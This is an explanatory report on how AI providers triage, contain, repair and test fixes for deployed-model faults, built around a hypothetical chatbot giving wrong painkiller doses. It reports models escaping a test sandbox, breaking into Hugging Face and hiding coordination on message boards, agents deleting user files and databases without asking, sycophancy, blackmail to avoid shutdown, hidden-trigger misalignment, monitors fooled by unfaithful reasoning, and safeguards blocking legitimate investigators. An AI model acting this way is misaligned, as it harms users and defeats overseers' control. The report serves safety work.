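When two pharmacists report that the chatbot recommended ten times the right dose of a painkiller, nobody at the provider knows the cause, and finding it may take weeks. Meanwhile, about two people a day will fall ill. The provider has to judge how serious the problem is and choose a quick way to limit the harm.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of how to limit harm quickly in *Deployment corrections*. Drawing on computer security, they urged AI developers to prepare, before anything goes wrong, a range of ways to restrict a model after release. They focused on catastrophes, but most of their advice also suits ordinary harms. The advice works only while the provider controls access to the model, and they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable once the weights are public.

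### Triage

Triage means checking a signal and deciding how urgently to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues separate real incidents from false alarms and from "benign positives", such as an approved security test that looks like an attack. In the painkiller case, staff would find the reported conversation in the logs and ask a saved copy of the system the same question. Because the answers vary, one correct answer doesn't rule out the fault. If the fault appears in one answer in 100, staff need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they still can't reproduce it, a pharmacist's screenshot is enough reason to proceed.

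Next, staff rate the severity, ideally on a scale agreed in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. This scale would suit the chatbot badly because it grades the model's conduct rather than the damage, and a tenfold dose could kill someone despite being an innocent mistake.

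Staff also need to know how many people the problem has reached, whether that number is rising, which languages and versions are affected, and whether any deployer uses the same search tool.

Before changing anything, they should copy the conversations, the system prompt, the model version and the dose tables, because a fix can erase evidence, as one did at OpenAI. In July 2026, models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models had earlier turned an internal software server into a message board. When their activity crashed the server, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The people leading the response did not know that the board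 existed, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the models had built a new board. A copy of the old server would have preserved the messages, which might have shown the security team that it was dealing with more than an outage.

One named person should have the authority to act. It makes sense to start the deadline for acting at the first credible report rather than at confirmation, because people keep falling ill during the checks. If the system is making two people ill a day, one more person falls ill, on average, for every 12 hours of checking, and about four fall ill if the report is left until after the weekend.

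### Choosing a containment measure

The table lists the main options for a hosted system. The times are rough estimates for a provider that has already built and rehearsed the controls.

| Measure | Time needed | What speaks for it | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a type of request | Hours | Everything else keeps working | Correct answers to the same questions; reworded requests may get through |
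| Disable a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Staff need not know which requests are dangerous | Every task that needs the tool |
| Restrict users | Minutes for a known account | Stops an abuser without affecting most others | Access for innocent people caught by the same rule; abusers can open new accounts |
| Slow the rollout | Minutes | Keeps the fault from reaching more people | Little, but it does not help those who already have the new version |
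| Roll back | About a day | Removes a whole update, even if nobody knows which part is at fault | The update's improvements, and products built on it; old faults return |
| Suspend the service | Minutes to hours | Stops all harm through the hosted system | Everything, including urgent uses |

O'Brien and colleagues also list hourly caps on each user's requests. These help when the harm depends on volume, as with spam, but a single answer can be enough to cause an overdose.

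For the painkiller fault, the filter on dose questions would block 200,000 conversations a day and prevent 1.8 illnesses. Suspending the whole chatbot would prevent the remaining 0.2 illnesses but block another 19.8 million conversations, or 99 million for each further illness prevented. The filter is clearly the better choice unless the overdoses begin to kill people.

Even the filter could do harm. It prevents about one illness for every 110,000 conversations it turns away, so it would cause more illness than it prevented if more than one in 110,000 of those users guessed a dose and became ill. A refusal should therefore tell users where they can immediately find the right dose, and the provider should keep monitoring complaints after turning the filter on.

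Rolling back the model would not help here, because the fault is in the tables behind the search tool. Before staff know this, they can undo whatever changed shortly before the first illness. If several things changed in the same week, undoing all of them is quicker than working out which one caused the problem, but users lose more. An older version may have the same fault, so O'Brien and colleagues include withdrawing several versions among their options.

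People who depend on an AI system need a substitute if it is withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, when few other products relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models as dependence on them grows. They suggest that providers and critical customers agree in advance on a substitute, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator, and that providers warn these customers first. A provider can also keep the service running for a list of approved users. Contracts should allow for emergency interruptions, because a guarantee of constant service puts pressure on the provider to restore a dangerous model.

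### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

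In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

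The update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model before launch, some of whom said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

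The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday, April 28 they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users had the faulty version for about five days, roughly the last two with the corrected prompt.

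It was sensible to use a fast, partial fix first and a slower, fuller one afterwards. The delay came earlier, when staff had to recognise a problem they had never decided to measure. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people but might not have revealed the fault sooner. The A/B test was already a small rollout, and its users liked the model because people tend to like flattery.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small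 updates and explain their known limitations. These changes mostly make a bad release less likely. They include no trigger for withdrawing an update and no deadline for staff to do so.

### Deleted files in July 2026

OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 models generally available on July 9, 2026, alongside an agent that could work across a user's apps and files (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). This time the company had measured the relevant risk before launch. In the system card, dated the same day, it disclosed that Sol, the most capable of the three models, took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work, and that monitoring of staff use had shown a similar increase. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and unsaved work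 may have been lost.

Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to prevent such damage, but relied on training for GPT-5.6. It said the absolute rates of misbehaviour were low and advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that within a week, three developers had described separate losses of local files or live data. One said that the damage began after the model had finished the task. On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, responded that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions were most common when users gave Codex full access to their computer without a sandbox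 (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach) or automatic review of its actions. According to his statement, the model tried to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

This explains lost personal files better than it explains lost databases. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that developers had also seen the model delete entire production databases, which usually run on other machines.

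The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's first measures were to update its developer documentation, steer users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards. The company also promised a fuller analysis within days. Full access remained available. Disabling it until the safeguards were ready would have protected people who never read the documentation, but it would also have interrupted automated work that needed such access. Changing the model could not restore deleted files, so there was a good case for at least requiring a sandbox or a fresh backup in the meantime.

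The warning before launch was honest and specific, but it left users to contain the risk. OpenAI could also have set a threshold for suspending full access, such as two confirmed losses of a home folder. It would then have had a response ready when the complaints arrived.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user alleges that lasertiger, another later model, caused similar damage costing more than $10,000. This single report is unconfirmed and does not show how common such failures are.

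### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a time limit for responding to the most severe alerts from its internal monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

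The rule puts the burden of proof on continuing. Without it, responders who are unsure tend to keep investigating while the activity runs on. Whether to stop depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the damage that a real problem would do in another hour, and C the cost of an hour's pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

pL > C, or p > C/L.

If an hour of a real break-in would do 1,000 times as much damage as an hour's pause, responders should pause whenever the alert has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being real. They can rarely rule out a problem with that much confidence in half an hour, so pausing by default is reasonable. The default for the painkiller fault should be the dose filter, because delay would lead to one illness every 12 hours on average, while a suspension would prevent about 830,000 conversations every hour.

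As announced, the rule covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended the monitoring to any use of its Astra model with tools. The monitoring does not cover conversations with a chatbot that has no tools. It takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something, and responders then have another 30 minutes, so a pause may come an hour after the first detection. That is too slow for some failures. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They recommend automatic responses where people would be too slow, and OpenAI says it ultimately wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems.

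A response deadline that runs from detection also never starts if the monitor misses the problem. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved its monitors with the hindsight of that incident, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

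### False stops and the authority to act

If a company stops its system too often, customers lose work, some move to a competitor, and staff begin to dismiss alerts. Suppose human reviewers receive 200 alerts about the chatbot each day, and 5% take more than 30 minutes to resolve. A rule that pauses the chatbot whenever an alert is unresolved after 30 minutes would then pause it ten times a day, mostly for false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues recommend graded responses, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filters and a high one for a shutdown.

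A block can also stop the people who are trying to repair the damage. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* describes how commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with analysing the break-in, so it turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A security executive quoted in the article says that no leading provider offered a verified way for legitimate investigators to get past such blocks. A list of approved investigators, drawn up before an emergency, would address this.

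Hurried changes can themselves cause failures. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration update on July 25, 2026 disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers for a total of about 85 minutes. A complete outage of that length would interrupt about 1.2 million ChatGPT conversations. An emergency filter is also a change to a live system, although the incident report does not describe this update as a safety measure. Staff should therefore rehearse each measure and know how to reverse it.

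Delay and haste can both do damage, so the provider should decide in advance who may act in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that begins to misbehave between one and two in the morning. By five, the security team suspects a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down because the plan allows it. Without that permission, the team leader would have to wake someone up or risk being blamed for an expensive mistake. OpenAI's usual procedure, in which an advisory group recommends safeguards and the leadership decides, is better suited to a launch than to an emergency like this.

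Providers can give several people the authority to stop a system. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord that halts work, and Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after complaints about defects. This makes it less likely that one absent or reluctant manager delays a stop, but it makes false stops more likely. Providers can offset this by using the mildest measure that works and by not punishing people for false alarms raised in good faith.

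Much of the 2023 proposal now appears in OpenAI's published procedures. The company's incident response plan has similar stages, from triage to lasting repairs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. With GPT-5.6, it reserved the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted users and let people blocked by a safeguard retry on a less capable model. OpenAI has published much less about when it would withdraw a product that millions of people rely on, or what those people would use instead.

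Restarting should be harder than stopping, because there is time to examine the evidence before a restart. When AstraZeneca paused a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill, it needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue. The chatbot's provider could let anyone on the medical safety rota switch on the dose filter, but require signatures from the head of medical safety and the chief risk officer to switch it off, once the permanent repair has been tested.

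## Removing the cause and testing whether it is gone

Even with the dose filter on, the painkiller fault makes somebody ill about every five days, and the filter blocks 200,000 conversations a day. The provider can lift the filter only once engineers have found the cause of the fault, removed it and tested the result. A repair may look complete when it is not, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when unauthorised activity by its models resumed within days of a first repair.

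### Finding the cause

Engineers begin by reproducing the failure, because a fault they can produce at will takes much less testing to study. Suppose the exact question one pharmacist reported produces the fault once in 100 answers. Each experiment then takes about 300 answers, a thousandth of the number needed with dose questions in general.

Next, engineers look for the change that caused the fault. Suppose the provider made eight changes in the week before the first illness. The engineers can undo four of them on a saved copy of the system, ask the pharmacist's question 300 times and see whether the fault persists. They then know which four to search next, and after three rounds only one suspected change is left.

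This shortcut assumes that one change is to blame, but OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update to a single change. Eight changes have 256 possible combinations, so testing them all at 300 answers each would take 76,800 answers. That is easy if the changes are to instructions or tools, but changes to training would require training another model for each combination.

In the example, engineers suspect the new dose tables. Restoring the old tables stops the fault, and reinstalling the new ones makes it return. Engineers should do both, because about one time in 20 a fault this rare will not show up in 300 answers even though it is still there. They should also find out how the tables got mixed up. Suppose the script that imports them matches rows by position instead of by medicine name. If engineers correct only the tables, the next import will mix them up again.

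Staff can also use the script to find sibling failures, which are other faults with the same cause. The script may have imported the tables of children's doses and of medicines that people should not combine. Nobody has complained about those tables yet, but staff now know to check them.

Sometimes a system fails even though each part seems to work in isolation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it. The cause may then lie in the product's design. If the chatbot had displayed the official leaflet beside each dose, some users would have noticed the mistake.

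Causes in training are harder to trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. This concentration helped OpenAI trace the habit to a reward signal in that personality's training, which gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors.

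The other third of the mentions were sibling failures. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers train on the model's outputs. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions rose again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit of giving overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way.

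In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: the safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

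They had several reasons for this conclusion. Better safety data improved the model's behaviour, and later reinforcement learning (training by reward) improved it further instead of undoing the gain. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was falling back on patterns learned from fiction before its safety training. This evidence is good but indirect, because a repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

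### The corrective-action loop

Reliability engineers, who study how and how often products fail, organise such work in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. According to the US Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken*, its purpose is to generate corrective actions that prevent failures from recurring. *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), a US military handbook, covers reporting and analysing failures, confirming that they were real, taking corrective action and closing the report, and provides for a Failure Review Board. A more recent version for the space industry, ISO's *Space systems — Failure reporting, analysis and corrective action (FRACA) process requirements* (2025), also requires checking the corrective action itself and analysing trends across failures.

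Engineers call the loop "closed" because every report has to end in a decision. A pharmacist's complaint about the chatbot would stay open until somebody had confirmed the fault, traced it to the import script, repaired the script and shown that the repair worked. Comparing closed reports reveals trends. If three different faults in a year all come from imported tables, the provider should replace its import process instead of repairing a fourth fault.

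Pan and colleagues want AI providers to adopt this loop, with some adjustments. Retraining a model, revising a policy and tightening a permission all count as repairs, and each creates a new version of the system. Evidence about the old version may no longer apply, so staff have to retest whatever the change affects. If a system modifies itself by learning from experience, every change it keeps also counts as a repair, and somebody needs to check it.

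Pan and colleagues also insist on recording exposure, meaning how much people used the system. If reports of wrong doses halve after a repair, but bad publicity has also halved the number of questions about doses, the repair has not reduced the rate of wrong doses.

### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

The table sets out the main repairs for a hosted system. The times are rough estimates.

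| Repair | Cause or effect? | Time | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Removes a cause in the instructions; otherwise only discourages the effect | Minutes to hours | Other answers that depend on the same instructions |
| Input and output filters | Block the effect | Hours to days | Harmless requests and correct answers |
| Narrower permissions | Block the effect | Minutes to days | Tasks that need the permission |
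| Further training on corrected examples | May remove the cause, but often only suppresses the behaviour | Days to weeks | Other skills, and the value of the test |
| Removal of data and retraining | Removes the cause if engineers find all the relevant data | Months | Useful knowledge from the same data |
| Machine unlearning | Usually suppresses the knowledge | Hours to days | Related knowledge, and sometimes general ability |
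| Retirement | Removes the model or feature; its successor may have the same fault | Minutes to switch off, months to prepare | Everything people used it for |

The painkiller fault is an easy case because its cause is a script. Engineers can correct the script in a day, import the tables again and compare every row with the official doses. Changing the model would not fix the fault, because even a chatbot instructed to check every dose carefully would be checking against the wrong table.

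Changing a model's instructions works well when the old instructions caused the problem. Otherwise the model still has the habit, and it may not always follow an instruction to resist it. OpenAI used an instruction as a stopgap to keep its coding agent Codex from mentioning goblins, which was reasonable for a verbal tic. For a dangerous habit, a provider would need something that works even when the model ignores the instruction.

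The emergency filter is an input filter that turns away every question about doses. An output filter could instead compare each recommended dose with the official maximum and block only the answers that exceed it. Even if it wrongly blocked 0.1% of correct answers, it would turn away about 200 conversations a day instead of 200,000. It takes longer to build and needs its own copy of the official doses. The provider should keep the output filter after repairing the script, because it would also catch wrong doses that have a different cause.

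Narrower permissions suit agents, which can do damage with their tools. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, so that the agent cannot override it. If the chatbot can draft e-mails but only the user can send them, a wrong address does no harm unless the user overlooks it. The model still tends to get addresses wrong, and users lose the convenience of automatic sending.

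### Training the fault away

Suppose the tables were correct and the model had learned the wrong dose in training. The obvious repair is to train it further on corrected examples, but it may learn the right answers to those examples and little else.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on a set of fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

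Training on cases like this test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations, so a provider that looked only at the test would have wrongly declared the fault repaired. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

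The researchers had more success with examples that did not resemble the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this material produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the audits. Without the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to where it had started. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

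Anthropic studied its own models with its own tests, and it acknowledges that the tests cannot rule out misbehaviour in other situations. Still, the comparison supports the rule that engineers should never judge a repair by the examples they used to make it. Anthropic now follows a similar rule. Its staff form a hypothesis about the cause, test it by experiment, and look for a solution that also works on a test they have kept out of training. They then apply the solution to a large training run and watch for unexpected effects.

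Corrective training can also hide a fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, a kind of training already known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on standard questions. When they told the model to format its answers like code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on standard questions.

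With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is only about ten bad answers in 2,400, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A related experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers mixed poisonous fish recipes with four times as many harmless recipes for other dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, but gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who never mentions fish would therefore pass this model. Dubiński and colleagues note that their experiments are small and artificial, but real training data do mix good and bad examples.

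The same corrective training may also work on one model and fail on the next. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because their earlier training had used different documents about how they should behave. A provider therefore has to retest an old repair on each new model. Further training can also erase a model's existing skills. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model may lose its knowledge of rare conditions or particular groups of patients in this way, which would leave gaps where doctors least expect them.

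### Whether removed knowledge stays away

Machine unlearning trains a model to lose specific knowledge, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never seen the material. Providers might use it to remove a person's private data or dangerous technical knowledge. It is much cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open-weight language model. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the material to be removed from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One further training pass over that material brought accuracy back to about 77%, so the method seems to have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Several rounds of stronger unlearning could do lasting damage, but usually ruined the model's other abilities as well. Xu and colleagues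 found only one case that looked like permanent removal without such damage.

Training on the removed material is a severe test. A provider of a hosted model can avoid such training, but the material may return even without it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model unlearn facts about invented authors and then trained it on harmless material that did not contain those facts. Some of the facts came back, so ordinary updates could accidentally undo an unlearning repair. Unlearning many differently worded versions of each fact made the removal more durable.

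Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the provider wants to keep. *PULSE* (2025) tested it on a model that handles both images and text. Removing knowledge from later fine-tuning lowered the model's performance on a general test by at most about 10%, but removing knowledge from its original training lowered it by more than 90%. After five rounds of unlearning, the model had lost almost all its general ability. A provider that receives a new removal request every month could not rely on such a method.

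Leaving dangerous material out of the original training usually works better than removing the knowledge afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered such material from the data before training, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining, more than ten times as much as the best repairs made after training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had been made to unlearn the knowledge regained it within 50 training steps, compared with 350 for a model that had never seen the material. A third method confined the knowledge to one part of the network during training so that developers could remove it, and that model also took 350 steps to regain it.

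Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on how precisely developers filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring knowledge that had been filtered out token by token took 13 times as much training text as restoring unlearned knowledge. When developers had removed whole documents instead, it took only 1.5 times as much. The gap between unlearning and filtering grew with model size, which is discouraging for developers who hope to repair the largest models by unlearning.

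Two papers from late 2026 disagree about how much further this approach can go. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during the original training, in addition to filtering it, more than doubled the resistance to later retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how researchers measure resistance. Rescaling the parameters of a model trained on unfiltered data raised the number of updates needed to learn the harmful material from 125 to 225, while the filtered model needed only 150. Slow relearning can therefore have causes other than missing knowledge, and the paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers allow for this.

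The objection weakens the claim that filtering protects open-weight models from determined attackers. It matters less for a hosted model, where the provider controls all further training and mainly needs the model not to give the harmful answer in ordinary use. But filtering requires training a new model, and a provider cannot wait months while people fall ill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests a compromise in which developers first make the old model unlearn the material and then train a new model to imitate its answers. The new model resists relearning better than the old one, though this still requires another training run.

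If the chatbot's model had learned the wrong dose in training, the provider should probably combine these repairs. It could keep the output filter for now, train the model further on a wide range of medical questions, and remove the bad source from the data for the next model. Only the last step would count as eradication, and only if engineers found every copy of the source.

### The closure test

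Under the painkiller plan, the provider closes the entry after 30 million live conversations without a new case. This is a weak test, because even if the repair did nothing, the provider would have a 5% chance of passing with perfect monitoring and a 9% chance with a classifier that recognises 80% of harms. Passing shows that the rate has probably fallen, but not by how much.

A stronger test would show that harm has fallen at least tenfold, from one in 10 million conversations to one in 100 million. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million effectively monitored conversations without a harm. Let r be the target rate, N the number of conversations a day and s the sensitivity of the monitoring. The number of clean days needed for 95% confidence is

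T = 3 / (rNs).

With 20 million conversations a day and a sensitivity of 80%, the provider effectively monitors 16 million a day, so the test length T is about 19 days. If the true sensitivity is 71%, which is also compatible with finding 80 of 100 planted cases, the test takes 22 days.

The formula also assumes that harms occur independently. If they tend to come in pairs, for example because people share a bad answer with a relative, the provider needs about 38 days. The assumption mattered when Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars in California left self-driving mode. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the events varied from month to month about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from no change.

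A good repair can fail this test. Even if the true rate has fallen fiftyfold, the provider has a 45% chance of detecting at least one harm in the 19 days. If it detects one, staff should find out why the harm occurred. If the cause is the same as before, the repair has failed, however low the rate. If the cause is different, the harm needs its own entry in the plan, and the provider may want to continue the first test. With one harm, the test needs about 30 days in total to support the same claim. The provider has to allow for this extension from the start, because a second chance to pass raises the risk of wrongly approving a repair from 5% to nearly 8%.

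The provider can test the repaired chatbot more safely by leaving the filter on. The chatbot writes an answer to each real dose question, and the provider checks that answer but shows the user only the filter's usual refusal. If the provider lifted the filter instead and the repair had failed, about four people would fall ill before it could be 95% sure of noticing the failure. Testing with the filter on takes the same 19 days, which leaves the engineers 31 of the plan's 50 days for the repair, but users receive another 3.8 million refusals.

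Before starting the 19 days, testers can catch many bad repairs by asking their own questions. Some of these should be held-out variants, which are versions of the failed question that the engineers have not seen. They might ask about a different painkiller or a child's dose, or put the question in another language or in a table. The fishing-trip result suggests also including prompts that resemble whatever caused the fault. Once testers show the engineers a held-out question that failed, it is no longer held out, so testers need a reserve of new ones.

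Regression tests check whether the repair has broken something that used to work. They include ordinary questions and every fault that the provider has repaired before. These tests need to be large. If 3,000 dose questions reveal no new errors, the repair could still have spoiled up to one answer in 1,000, or 200 answers a day. That would be worse than a fault that made two people ill a day. To lower that limit to two answers a day, testers need about 300,000 questions.

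The provider can then lift the filter and begin a watch period, in which staff monitor the fault more closely than usual and can switch the filter back on at once. The period should last at least until the next import of dose tables, when the old fault would be most likely to return, and long enough for late complaints to arrive. Ninety days with no detected harm, at 80% sensitivity, would lower the upper limit on the rate of harm to about one in 480 million conversations. Complaints are particularly valuable during this time because they do not depend on the classifier and may reveal cases it systematically misses.

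The result applies only to the version tested. If the provider retrains the model or changes the search tool, it should repeat the variants and regression tests, which take hours, and decide whether the change is large enough to repeat the 19 days as well. A provider that updates its chatbot every week will never have 19 days with one version. It can still combine the evidence across versions if the updates do not affect medical answers, but somebody has to check that.

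### Retirement

When a repair keeps failing its test, the provider can retire the feature or the whole model. This is the most complete way to stop the harm, but it also takes the most away from users. Permanently withdrawing the invented chatbot's dose answers might be reasonable, but retiring the whole chatbot because of one import script would be absurd.

People can object strongly when a company withdraws a model, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions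 of users, so this was still several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

A provider that retires a model for safety reasons would face the same objections OpenAI faced over GPT-4o, although OpenAI did not retire that model to repair a particular fault. These objections are hard to weigh because the people most attached to an agreeable chatbot, as GPT-4o was when it became too flattering in April 2025, may include those it harms most. Their loss is still real, and suddenly cutting off a lonely person's daily companion could itself do harm. Users whose work depends on a model have a simpler claim to notice and a tested replacement.

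Giving notice also carries a risk, because people can keep using the faulty model until it is withdrawn. If the painkiller fault could not be repaired, 30 days' notice would lead to about 60 more illnesses, or six with the dose filter on. A provider can shorten the period by withdrawing the dangerous feature immediately and the rest of the model later. It can also offer more help to the few people who depend on the model most, such as a way to export their conversations.

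Even retiring a model may leave the cause of its fault in place, as the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed. A successor may share the old model's training data or be trained on its answers, and if the weights were public, other people's copies keep running. Before moving users to the replacement, the provider should therefore run it through the tests that the old model failed. The provider should also keep a secure copy of the retired model, because engineers will need it to find out whether a fault that reappears has the same cause.

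## What vehicle recalls achieve and what AI can copy

A recall is the formal correction or withdrawal of a product that users already have. Regulators usually respond to a harmful medicine with a warning, but carmakers have to repair dangerous faults. Vehicle recalls are therefore a closer model for an AI provider that has found a fault it can fix.

### From complaint to repair

American car makers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from the public. Makers also send it early-warning data every quarter, such as warranty claims and reports of deaths and injuries blamed on a defect. The data include the number of vehicles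 built, so NHTSA can calculate rates.

Staff rate each hazard by how often it occurs, how badly it hurts people and whether a driver would notice it in time. On NHTSA's sample scale, a fault that can cause severe injury without warning gets the highest rating once it reaches the second of five frequency levels, while an equally harmful fault that drivers would notice has to reach the fourth. The chatbot's painkiller fault would count as unnoticeable, because most users cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one.

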